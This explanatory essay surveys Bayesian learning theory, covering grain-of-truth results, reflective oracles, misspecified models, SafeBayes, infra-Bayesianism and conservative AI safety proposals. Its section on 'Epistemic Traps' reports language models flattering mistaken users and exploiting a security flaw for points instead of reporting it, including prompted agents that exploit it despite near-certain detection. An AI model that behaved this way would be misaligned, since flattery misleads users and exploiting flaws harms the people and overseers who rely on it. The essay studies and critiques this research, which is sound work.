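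The theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, however patient the players are. In these games, each player can guarantee a higher payoff by randomizing than by repeating any one action. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem also covers every game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives. This second version does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because an impatient player does best to defect whatever the opponent does.

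Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, and its premise can be met. Players who start in a Nash equilibrium, each certain of the other's strategy, satisfy it trivially. Nachbar concludes that the players' beliefs must already contain something like an equilibrium before the first round, whereas the hope had been that cautious players would reach one by learning. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in a class. Under this weaker requirement, Norman finds that Bayesian players can learn to play an equilibrium in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games.

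### Payoffs that nobody can balance exactly

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young change the payoffs of a game such as matching pennies and place no restriction on the players' beliefs or learning rules. They add a small random amount to every payoff before play begins, drawing each amount independently from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs.

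In matching pennies, both players can forecast accurately only if at least one of them randomizes. If Ann were certain to show heads, Bob would foresee it and show tails, and if she foresaw that, she would show tails too. But a player who maximizes expected payoff will randomize only when the two actions have exactly the same expected payoff.

Suppose the players care only about the current round, and Ann's payoff for matching on heads is 1 + a instead of 1. If she thinks Bob will show heads with probability p, her actions are equally good only when

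p = 2 ÷ (4 + a)

Ann's forecast p can depend on the history of play but not on a, because her own payoffs carry no information about Bob. There are 4^n possible histories after n rounds, so only countably many forecasts are possible over the whole game. Each forecast would make her indifferent at exactly one value of a. Since a is drawn from a continuous distribution, it has probability zero of equaling any of these values, so Ann will almost surely never be indifferent. The same applies to Bob.

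Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they may accept a loss now to influence what the opponent does later. Foster and Young show that accurate forecasts would still require both players to randomize for many rounds in a row, and that the payoffs for which this is optimal have probability zero.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. The players may discount the future at any rate. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that play fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium and that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not tend to zero. This applies even to a player who correctly averages over all the payoffs an opponent might have, because the resulting forecasts can still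 be wrong for the actual opponent.

### Reflective oracles

Suppose Ann and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's code. Ann could predict Bob by running his code, but if Bob predicts Ann by running hers, neither will ever finish. In 2015 Fallenstein and co-authors proposed avoiding this infinite regress with what they called a reflective oracle.

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. To query a reflective oracle, one specifies a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program prints 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

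The random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a contrary program that asks the oracle whether it will itself print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. Leike and colleagues note that this is the only consistent answer for such a program.

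If a program stalls, the oracle consistently assigns its missing probability to one output or another, so every program defines a complete strategy. This removes the obstacle that stalling programs created for Solomonoff's predictor.

A player can now find an opponent's probability of showing heads without running the opponent's program. The player asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten such questions determine it to within a thousandth.

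Ann can also use the oracle to choose between two actions whose values may be tied. Let V(H) and V(T) be the values of heads and tails to her, on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that prints 1 with probability (V(H) − V(T) + 1) ÷ 2 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds one half. The oracle answers yes if heads is better and no if tails is better. If they are tied, it may answer at random, in which case Ann's choice is random too.

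Leike and colleagues considered the class of all strategies that programs with such an oracle can carry out. They also showed that the oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to its answers. The program numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it considers rounded answers to the first k queries, runs the relevant programs for k steps, and checks that the answers do not contradict the programs' output. It then looks for answers to one more query, with greater precision, that fit the earlier ones.

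### A large class that contains its own best responses

The 2016 paper concentrated on players who use Thompson sampling. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), two of whom co-wrote that paper, write that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They state and prove one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

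Their class contains every strategy that a program can carry out with one fixed reflective oracle. This includes every ordinary computable strategy, because a program can ignore the oracle. To show that the class also contains best responses, they first construct a mixture that dominates every strategy in the class and prove that the mixture itself belongs to the class. Ann can use this mixture as her forecast of Bob. Her environment then consists of a computable game and an opponent who plays the mixture, so a program with the oracle can calculate how good each of her actions is and choose the best one, using the method for tied values. Her Bayes-optimal strategy is therefore in the class, and Bob's prior gives it positive weight.

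For a known repeated game with computable payoffs, the convergence theorem of Kalai and Lehrer now applies. If all players are Bayesian and use the mixture to forecast the others, play almost surely comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every positive ε. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomize and could, for example, always break ties in favour of heads. But that deterministic strategy may lie outside the class, since the oracle does not reveal whether two values are exactly tied.

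The problem is harder when the players do not know the game, or even that other players exist. The game may also be a single endless interaction instead of many repetitions. Bayes-optimal players can fail in this setting, as in the trap example. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, whose strategy also belongs to the class if the prior weights sum to one and are suitably computable. Then, for any computable game and any positive ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of the best response to the others tends to one.

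All of these strategies can be limit-computable. Leike and colleagues compare a limit-computing program to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. As with estimates of Solomonoff's forecasts, nobody can tell how close that answer is to the final one. The convergence theorems apply only to players who use the exact strategies, so they give no error bound for a player who stops the calculation early.

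### How the solution avoids the impossibility results

The class satisfies nearly all of Nachbar's conditions, including closure under relabelling actions, but it violates the requirement that every random strategy have a deterministic companion. For games with two actions, Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a contrary strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what program number t would do and then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is program number n for some n, and in round n it takes an action that the contrary strategy would never take, so it cannot follow the contrary strategy throughout. The contrary strategy also has a number, and in the round with that number, the oracle answers at random.

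Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because it requires payoffs drawn from a continuous range. Only countably many payoffs are computable, so such a draw has probability zero of producing a computable payoff, and the two theorems concern different games. Wyeth and colleagues add that the argument against exact ties would fail in their setting anyway. The mixture includes programs that sometimes never finish, and the oracle determines how their missing probability is assigned. It can therefore shift a player's forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

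But all the players must consult the same reflective oracle, and there are many. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, although they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. The assumption also partly supports Nachbar's conclusion, because the players must agree in advance on how to resolve every query that involves circular reasoning, even though they don't have to know each other's strategies in advance.

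### Agents that also predict themselves

The players so far treat their own actions as free choices and predict only what others will do. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its percepts. The action probabilities differ between universes, so they no longer cancel out of Bayes's rule, and an agent's own action can be evidence about its surroundings, including other agents.

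This matters most when agents resemble each other. Suppose two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used above. An ordinary player would defect, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does. But an agent that believes there is a 90 per cent chance that the other copy will make the same choice as it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 if it defects, so it cooperates.

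Philosophers call this evidential decision theory because it evaluates an action by what the action would indicate about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause, and it recommends defecting because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. The dispute is over whether the correlation between the copies' choices gives either copy a reason to cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes the evidential side, arguing that an agent that is part of the world should consider its similarity to other agents.

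If such agents have a grain of truth, they come to play what the paper calls an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then close to the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The equilibrium is called subjective because the agents' beliefs about their similarity can be wrong. It can also differ from a Nash equilibrium, for example when copies cooperate.

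The grain of truth is harder to guarantee here, because an agent's list must include a universe that contains the agent itself. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a self-predicting version of AIXI, but they assumed that the agent's policy was among those it considered, without constructing a class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a suitable class for that agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses reflective oracles, along with a Solomonoff prior over whole universes. Other things being equal, this prior gives more weight to a universe with similar agents than to one with dissimilar agents, because a program can describe similar agents more briefly. The agents therefore expect others to resemble them to some degree before seeing any evidence of it.

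## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Nobody can build an exact reflective oracle, so real players cannot rely on one for a grain of truth. Most practical learners have a similar problem. A statistician who fits a straight line to sales figures seldom believes that the relationship is exactly straight. When every hypothesis with positive weight is false, the learner's model is misspecified. The posterior probabilities still add up to one, so updating divides all of the probability among false hypotheses.

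### The closest hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that if the observations are independent and identically distributed, and some technical conditions hold, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true environment. Jewson (2026) reviews this result and later versions of it in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*.

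Each observation changes the log-odds between two false hypotheses, and the average change is the difference between their divergences. Suppose a coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, and the learner considers only "40%" and "60%". The divergence is 0.046 for "40%" and 0.005 for "60%", so the log-odds in favour of "60%" grow by about 0.041 per toss on average. The chance that "40%" is ahead is still 13 per cent after 100 tosses, but it falls below one in a thousand after 1,000.

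If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. Each head adds ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41, to the log-odds in favour of "60%", and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log-odds therefore follow a symmetric random walk, which almost surely returns to zero infinitely often and passes every limit in both directions. As a result, the learner alternates forever between being nearly certain of "60%" and nearly certain of "40%".

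This learner becomes more confident as data accumulate. After 100 tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about 10, which gives odds of 58 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. The chance that the learner gives one of them more than 99 per cent of the probability is 27 per cent after 100 tosses and 91 per cent after 10,000. Changes of mind also become rare. In a long run of tosses, there is about a 41 per cent chance that the same hypothesis leads at least 90 per cent of the time. Berk's theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the probability ends up among the closest hypotheses, and here the two are tied for closest.

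In 2009 Cosma Shalizi extended Berk's result to many kinds of dependent data, such as time series. In this setting, the learner comes to favor the hypothesis with the lowest long-run average divergence per observation. For the machine that alternates between 1 and 0, this average is 0.69 for the "fair" hypothesis and 0.84 for "three-quarters", which is why the learner grew certain that a predictable sequence was random.

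### Why the closest hypothesis has no floor

The proof that a true hypothesis keeps its probability does not carry over to the closest false one. Let b be the closest hypothesis and let R be the reciprocal of its posterior. Bayes's rule gives

expected new R = old R × sum of t(a | x) × m(a | x) ÷ b(a | x)

The sum is at most 1 if b is true, because t and b cancel, but it can exceed 1 if b is false. For example, suppose a coin is fair and the hypotheses "40%" and "60%" have equal posteriors. The mixture then gives heads a probability of one half, and the sum for "60%" is 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.04. R is then no longer a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

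When no hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance that the closest one loses most of its probability. This matters even when one hypothesis is clearly closer than the others. Suppose again that the coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, and that "40%" and "60%" start with equal weight. The chance that the posterior on "60%" ever falls to 5 per cent or less is about 20 per cent. If "60%" were true, that chance would be about 4 per cent, and Ville's inequality would guarantee that it was at most 10 per cent. The posterior on "60%" still approaches 1 in the long run, but it is more likely to fall very low first.

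### Confidence in the wrong thing

A learner who knows that every hypothesis is false cannot read a posterior of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance that a hypothesis is true. Jewson describes another interpretation, which Bissiri and co-authors proposed in 2016. The posterior is the distribution over hypotheses that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the hypotheses' log loss on the data, averaged over the distribution, and the second is the distribution's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior. This definition applies even when every hypothesis is false, provided the learner cares about log loss.

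Under misspecification, the posterior can also have the wrong width. Suppose a learner estimates a length from many measurements and assumes that their errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, when it is really 2 cm. The estimate converges to the right length, but the learner's 95 per cent intervals are half as wide as they should be, so they contain the right length only 67 per cent of the time. More measurements do not help, because the intervals shrink at the same rate as the error in the estimate. Jewson explains that this problem is general, because in standard models the posterior is centred on the closest hypothesis but its spread no longer matches how much the estimate varies between samples.

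The closest hypothesis may not be the one the learner wants. Log loss becomes very large when a hypothesis gives an observation almost no probability, so a few strange observations can decide which hypothesis is closest. If recording errors add 1,000 cm to one measurement in a hundred, the closest normal distribution has its centre 10 cm too high. Statisticians can replace log loss with a loss that penalizes hypotheses less for such observations, but this changes which hypothesis counts as best. They also have to choose the scale of the new loss, which determines how confident the posterior becomes.

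### A regression that chose needlessly complex models

Misspecification can do serious harm even when the closest hypothesis is a good one, though Berk's result might suggest otherwise. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes an ordinary regression problem in which this happens.

In the simplest version, a learner predicts y from x. For each data point, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus normally distributed noise. If it lands tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The learner considers polynomial curves of every degree from 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise around the curve is equally large for every x. That assumption is false, because the points produced by tails have no noise. But the hypotheses include the correct curve, the flat line y = 0. The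 flat line with an intermediate noise level is the closest hypothesis to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence and gives the best predictions of y. The prior also favours simple curves.

After 100 data points, the learner predicts with a wavy curve that is far from zero for most values of x, even though the points at exactly zero lie on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen change the data so that the noise really is equal everywhere, standard Bayesian updating works very well.

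Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment has 50 possible predictors, of which only four matter, and about half of the data points are exactly zero. Over the first 100 observations, the average squared error of the Bayesian predictions is about three times that of the best hypothesis. The learner eventually recovers, but with 100 possible predictors it takes much longer. They conclude that with infinitely many predictors it would probably never recover, although their experiments cannot prove this.

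The complex hypotheses gain probability because a mixture of them can imitate the uneven noise. The flat line has a single noise level, which is too large for the points at zero and too small for the others. If many wavy curves all pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, their mixture gives a narrow forecast at x = 0 and a wider one at other values of x. The narrow forecast gives such high probability to half of the data that it outweighs the worse forecasts of the rest.

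Each curve in the mixture is a poor hypothesis, but the mixture is closer to the truth than the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a code based on the mixture would compress the data more than a code based on the best single hypothesis. In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture led the best hypothesis by an amount that had a probability below one in ten trillion under the learner's own prior. Such a lead is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model.

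In the published version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) distinguish this from benign misspecification, in which no mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one. They show that the posterior can fail to settle near the best hypothesis only if the mixture is often closer to the truth than that hypothesis. For the fair coin above, for example, an equal mixture of "40%" and "60%" is exactly right, though neither hypothesis is.

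### Learning more slowly

Their remedy is to raise every likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes's rule:

new posterior ∝ prior weight × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. A value in between makes each observation count for less.

A learning rate η restores the supermartingale if it is low enough that, for every rival g, the expected value of (g(a) ÷ b(a))^η under the true probabilities is at most 1. For the coin that lands heads 55 per cent of the time, this holds for every η up to about 0.49. With η = 0.49, the chance that the posterior on "60%" ever falls to 5 per cent drops from 20 per cent to about 5 per cent, but the learner needs about twice as many tosses to reach the same level of confidence. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that for such values of η, the new rule is mathematically the same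 as ordinary updating on a different list of hypotheses that does contain the truth. If the coin is fair, no positive learning rate works, because the two hypotheses are tied.

The right learning rate depends on the unknown truth, so the learner has to estimate it. Choosing the rate that minimizes the mixture's log loss fails because that criterion favors hypercompression. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, picks the rate with the lowest expected log loss when each forecast comes from a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. A mixture of individually poor hypotheses scores badly by this measure. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. It needed about twice as much data as in the problem with equal noise, which is reasonable because half of the points carry little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did about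 as well as standard updating.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they designed their data to cause trouble and call them "evilly chosen". The published version of their paper cites later work by Rianne de Heide, who found several real data sets on which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard updating. They acknowledge in the supplementary material that a lower learning rate cannot solve every problem of misspecification. Jewson notes that a single learning rate generally cannot correct the intervals for all the unknowns at once, even when correct intervals are the only aim.

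### Agents that are part of the world they model

A statistician can often improve a bad model, but Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent inside its own environment cannot add the true environment to its hypotheses this way. The agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. Such a model would also have to include the agent's own reasoning about the model, because the agent is part of the world.

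A hypothesis can be much shorter than what it describes, just as a short program can generate the digits of π, so an agent could have the exact laws of a vast universe among its hypotheses. But to update the probability of such a hypothesis, the agent would have to calculate the probabilities the hypothesis gives to its observations, which could require simulating the universe. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, base their version of the argument on this computational limit, noting that the physical world carries out far more computation than any agent in it can.

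Self-reference is a weaker obstacle, since reflective oracles show that agents can consistently have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like themselves. A hypothesis also needs to give the right probabilities only for what the agent observes, so an agent that observes only fair coin tosses can have a true hypothesis about them, even though the agent is part of the world. The argument therefore makes it very likely that an embedded agent's hypotheses are all false if the agent has limited computing power and observes people, markets or other agents, but it does not prove this for every embedded agent.

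One reply is that approximate hypotheses may predict well enough. There is a good argument for this when log loss is the measure of success. For a hypothesis with prior weight w, the limit of ln(1/w) on the mixture's extra log loss holds even if every hypothesis is false, so over n observations

average excess loss of the mixture ≤ average excess loss of the hypothesis + ln(1/w) ÷ n

where the excess is measured against the true probabilities. In the example of the fair coin, the learner's beliefs never settle, but its average excess loss is at most about 0.020 per toss in the long run. A longer list with hypotheses closer to one half would reduce this further.

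The regression experiment shows one limit of the reply. Its forecasts were excellent by log loss but poor for a learner who wanted the right curve rather than the right probabilities.

A hypothesis with a small average loss can also make a serious error. Suppose a hypothesis is exactly right except for one observation in a thousand, when it gives a probability of 0.1 to a certain outcome. Its average excess loss is only 0.0023, about a ninth of the figure for the fair coin. If that outcome is a bridge collapsing, relying on the hypothesis is dangerous. For agents, an approximation that is good for their usual actions may also be poor for others, and in a Berk-Nash equilibrium they may never find out. The reply therefore works better for a forecaster than for an agent whose rare decisions have large consequences.

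### Adding hypotheses later

A learner can sometimes notice that every hypothesis on its list is wrong. If 10,000 tosses give 5,000 heads, the number of heads is about 20 standard deviations from what either "40%" or "60%" predicts. Bayes's rule only compares these two hypotheses with each other, but a person who saw this result would want to add "50%" to the list.

In their 2016 paper *New Theory About Old Evidence*, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed rules for doing this, which they called open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the learner reserves some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which stands for everything nobody has thought of yet and has no definite likelihood. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the learner gives it part of the reserve as its prior weight, then updates it on all the data seen so far. In another version, the learner has no explicit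 reserve and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being on the current list.

Counting old data lets a new theory gain support by explaining known facts. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915 with general relativity, and most people regard this as strong evidence for the theory.

However, Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide later showed, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, that these proposals lose the usual guarantee that forecasts merge with the truth. The guarantee fails because new hypotheses can be designed to fit data already seen. Suppose a coin is fair, and a learner gives half of its probability to "fair" and keeps the other half in reserve. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was certain to produce exactly those 20 results and will land heads forever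 after. Even with a prior weight of only 0.001, this hypothesis becomes about 2,000 times as probable as "fair" because it fits the data perfectly. The next tail refutes it, but someone can then propose another. Even if each new hypothesis gets a smaller weight than the last, the proposer can compensate by waiting for more data. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis can therefore fall towards zero again and again.

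The retention proof fails because the prior now depends on the data. There are about a million possible sequences of 20 tosses, and the proposer would have made up a matching hypothesis for any of them. If each hypothesis would have received a weight of 0.001, the weights would in effect add up to more than 1,000.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair is to make the learner forward-looking, so that only data arriving after someone proposes a hypothesis count toward its probability. A simple rule of this kind gives the first new hypothesis 1/4 of the learner's current probability, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on, and reduces all the other posteriors in proportion. These reductions multiply the posterior on a true hypothesis by 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product never falls below 1/2. Between proposals, the reciprocal of the posterior is a supermartingale as before. So with probability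 at least 1 − d, the posterior on a true hypothesis from the original list never falls below half of d times its prior weight. If someone proposes the true hypothesis later, the same argument applies from then on.

A drawback of the simple rule is that a new theory gets no automatic credit for facts people already knew. For example, observations of Mercury's orbit made before 1915 would not count in favour of general relativity. The guarantee also depends on someone eventually proposing the true hypothesis, which may never happen for an agent that cannot represent its world exactly.

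### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, a hypothesis does not have to describe everything. It is a convex set of probability distributions, which means the set contains every weighted average of its members. For example, a hypothesis can be a rule for only the even digits of a sequence. Similarly, a household robot could have precise probabilities for how objects move, but only a set of possibilities for how people behave.

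For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and it chooses the action for which this worst case is highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process sets the exact probabilities each round. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4.

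Worst-case reasoning complicates updating because it can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose there are two possible worlds, A and B, and a signal that is equally likely to be red or green in both. If the signal is red, the agent receives 10 in A and 0 in B. If it is green, the agent chooses between a bet that pays 0 in A and 6 in B, and a safe payment of 2. Before the signal, planning to take the bet has an expected value of 5 in A and 3 in B, while planning to take the safe payment has an expected value of 6 in A and 1 in B. The bet is the better plan in the worst case, with a value of 3 rather than 1. But if the agent sees green and then considers only the remaining payments, the bet's worst case is 0 and the safe payment's is 2, so the agent switches to the safe payment.

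Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this switch. For each distribution, the agent records the expected reward from outcomes the observation has ruled out. After a green signal, the agent still counts the value of 5 from the red signal in world A, so the worst case for the bet is still 3 and the agent keeps to its plan. If each hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses, the rule reduces to Bayes's rule.

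### What the worst-case rule can guarantee

An infra-Bayesian agent can still start with many hypotheses and learn which ones hold. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over observations. The actual distribution may be a different member of the set in each round, and it may depend on the agent's past behaviour. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set it assigns, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

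They measure success by regret. Each hypothesis guarantees some reward per round, which is the highest worst-case reward an agent can achieve across the environments consistent with that hypothesis. The regret for a true hypothesis is this guaranteed reward times the number of rounds, minus the total reward the agent can expect in the least favourable of those environments. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis therefore earns on average almost as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, and possibly more.

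One of their bounds concerns tasks with T episodes of H steps each, S possible states and A actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

H × √(S³ × A × T)

The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the agent needs about 100 times as many episodes to reduce it tenfold. An earlier bound for the same problem grew with T to the power 2/3, which would require about 1,000 times as many. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

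This framework weakens the grain-of-truth condition but doesn't remove it, because the guarantee applies only if at least one set on the list is true. A set that contains every distribution is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. To guarantee the agent a higher reward, someone has to find narrower sets that are still true.

### The first experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

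Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems in which the agent's actions do not change the state of the world. Their most informative test has two arms, one that pays out with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3. In a safe world, neither arm carries any other risk. In a risky world, the better arm can also cause a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and considers the worst case instead, but it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

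| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helps the agent with the wrong prior, which still has a catastrophe rate of 64.5 per cent. When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to a regret of 39.6, which is what an agent would lose by choosing the worse arm 99 times.

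The Bayesian agent in this test has the true environment among its hypotheses, although Aryal and colleagues present their work as an answer to misspecification. The agent gives risky worlds a prior probability of 1 per cent, and that hypothesis keeps its probability in the usual way. The agent does badly because it may have to cause a catastrophe before it gets strong evidence of the danger. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case reasoning protects against a badly weighted prior when mistakes can do serious harm. It does not test what happens when the true environment is missing from both agents' hypotheses.

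The comparison with the two slot machines is also less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would choose the second machine too. They also test their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that always contains 1 dollar. A predictor puts 10 dollars in the opaque box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone. The agent correctly takes only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent. But it knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this tests its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

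### Language models and "epistemic traps"

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory of misspecified learning to language models. They argue that failures such as sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) can be rational responses to a false model of the world, and that better rewards alone may not remove them.

In their model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct the user. The user approves of agreement with probability p and of correction with probability q. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to one, so it has a single unknown θ, the probability of approval for agreeing. If it agrees a fraction f of the time, the value of θ closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence is

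θ = f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − q)

The agent agrees when θ is above one half and corrects when it is below. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, so that correction is the better policy. An agent that agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and keeps agreeing, while one that corrects estimates θ at 0.2 and keeps correcting, so both habits are Berk-Nash equilibria. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.4, an agent that agrees estimates θ at 0.2 and switches to correcting. Correcting then raises its estimate to 0.6, and it switches back. The agent always ends up correcting the user only when q is above one half and p is below it. An agent without the false assumption would do so whenever q is larger than p.

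Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. It then received a satisfaction score of 0 or 1. The researchers prompted the model to maximize this score and included the last ten rounds in the prompt. They tested a grid of 100 combinations of p and q, with ten runs of each.

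The results resembled the predictions. The models nearly always corrected the user when only correction usually earned a point, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. When both usually earned a point, the outcome varied a lot between runs. The models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both usually failed.

This pattern is weak evidence about beliefs because simpler rules produce much of it. For example, a model with no hypotheses about users might repeat its last action after a score of 1 and change it after a score of 0. It would switch in 80 per cent of rounds if both actions succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and in 20 per cent of rounds if both succeeded 80 per cent of the time. An agent can also get stuck on an inferior action without making a false assumption, because it may have no reason to question that action even when the true hypothesis is among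 those it considers.

In the second experiment, which concerns deception, a model chooses each round between reporting a security flaw, which always earns 10 points, and exploiting it, which earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if the model is caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the risk of being caught is below 45 per cent. In the theory, an agent that considers only risks of up to 10 per cent will settle on 10 per cent, the closest value available, even if it is caught every time. At that risk, it expects 80 points from exploiting, so it never switches to reporting.

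Xu and colleagues used prompts to create such agents. They told the "overconfident" agent that the risk was less than 10 per cent and that it rarely updated this belief, even after failures. They told the "pessimistic" agent that the risk was more than 90 per cent and that safety was its highest priority. A third agent had to estimate the risk from its experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. In all six models, the overconfident agent exploited the flaw almost every time, even when it was nearly certain to be caught. The pessimistic agent almost never did, even when there was no risk. The third agent exploited the flaw less often as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when the risk exceeded 45 per cent.

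Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's prior beliefs determine whether it is safe, and that developers should therefore design those beliefs directly. But the prompts told the models what to believe and, in the overconfident case, not to learn from failure. The results are useful evidence that these models follow such instructions even when the scores contradict them, but they do not show that the models have a limited list of hypotheses of their own, or that training gives them one. To support that claim, an experiment would have to measure the probabilities that models act on without dictating them, and find that these stay wrong as contrary evidence accumulates.

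## A safety check that relies on the true hypothesis keeping its weight

If the posterior probability of the true hypothesis will probably never fall below a known level, the hypotheses above that level probably include the true one. An AI system can check all of these hypotheses and avoid any action that at least one of them predicts will be harmful, without knowing which is true. Several safety proposals since 2020 use this idea. They differ in what the hypotheses describe and in what the system does when the hypotheses' predictions differ.

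### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the idea to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent ranks its hypotheses about the environment by posterior probability and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then calculates each policy's expected reward under every selected hypothesis and prefers the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

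An agent this pessimistic would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. In every round, the agent draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy's worst-case reward is zero.

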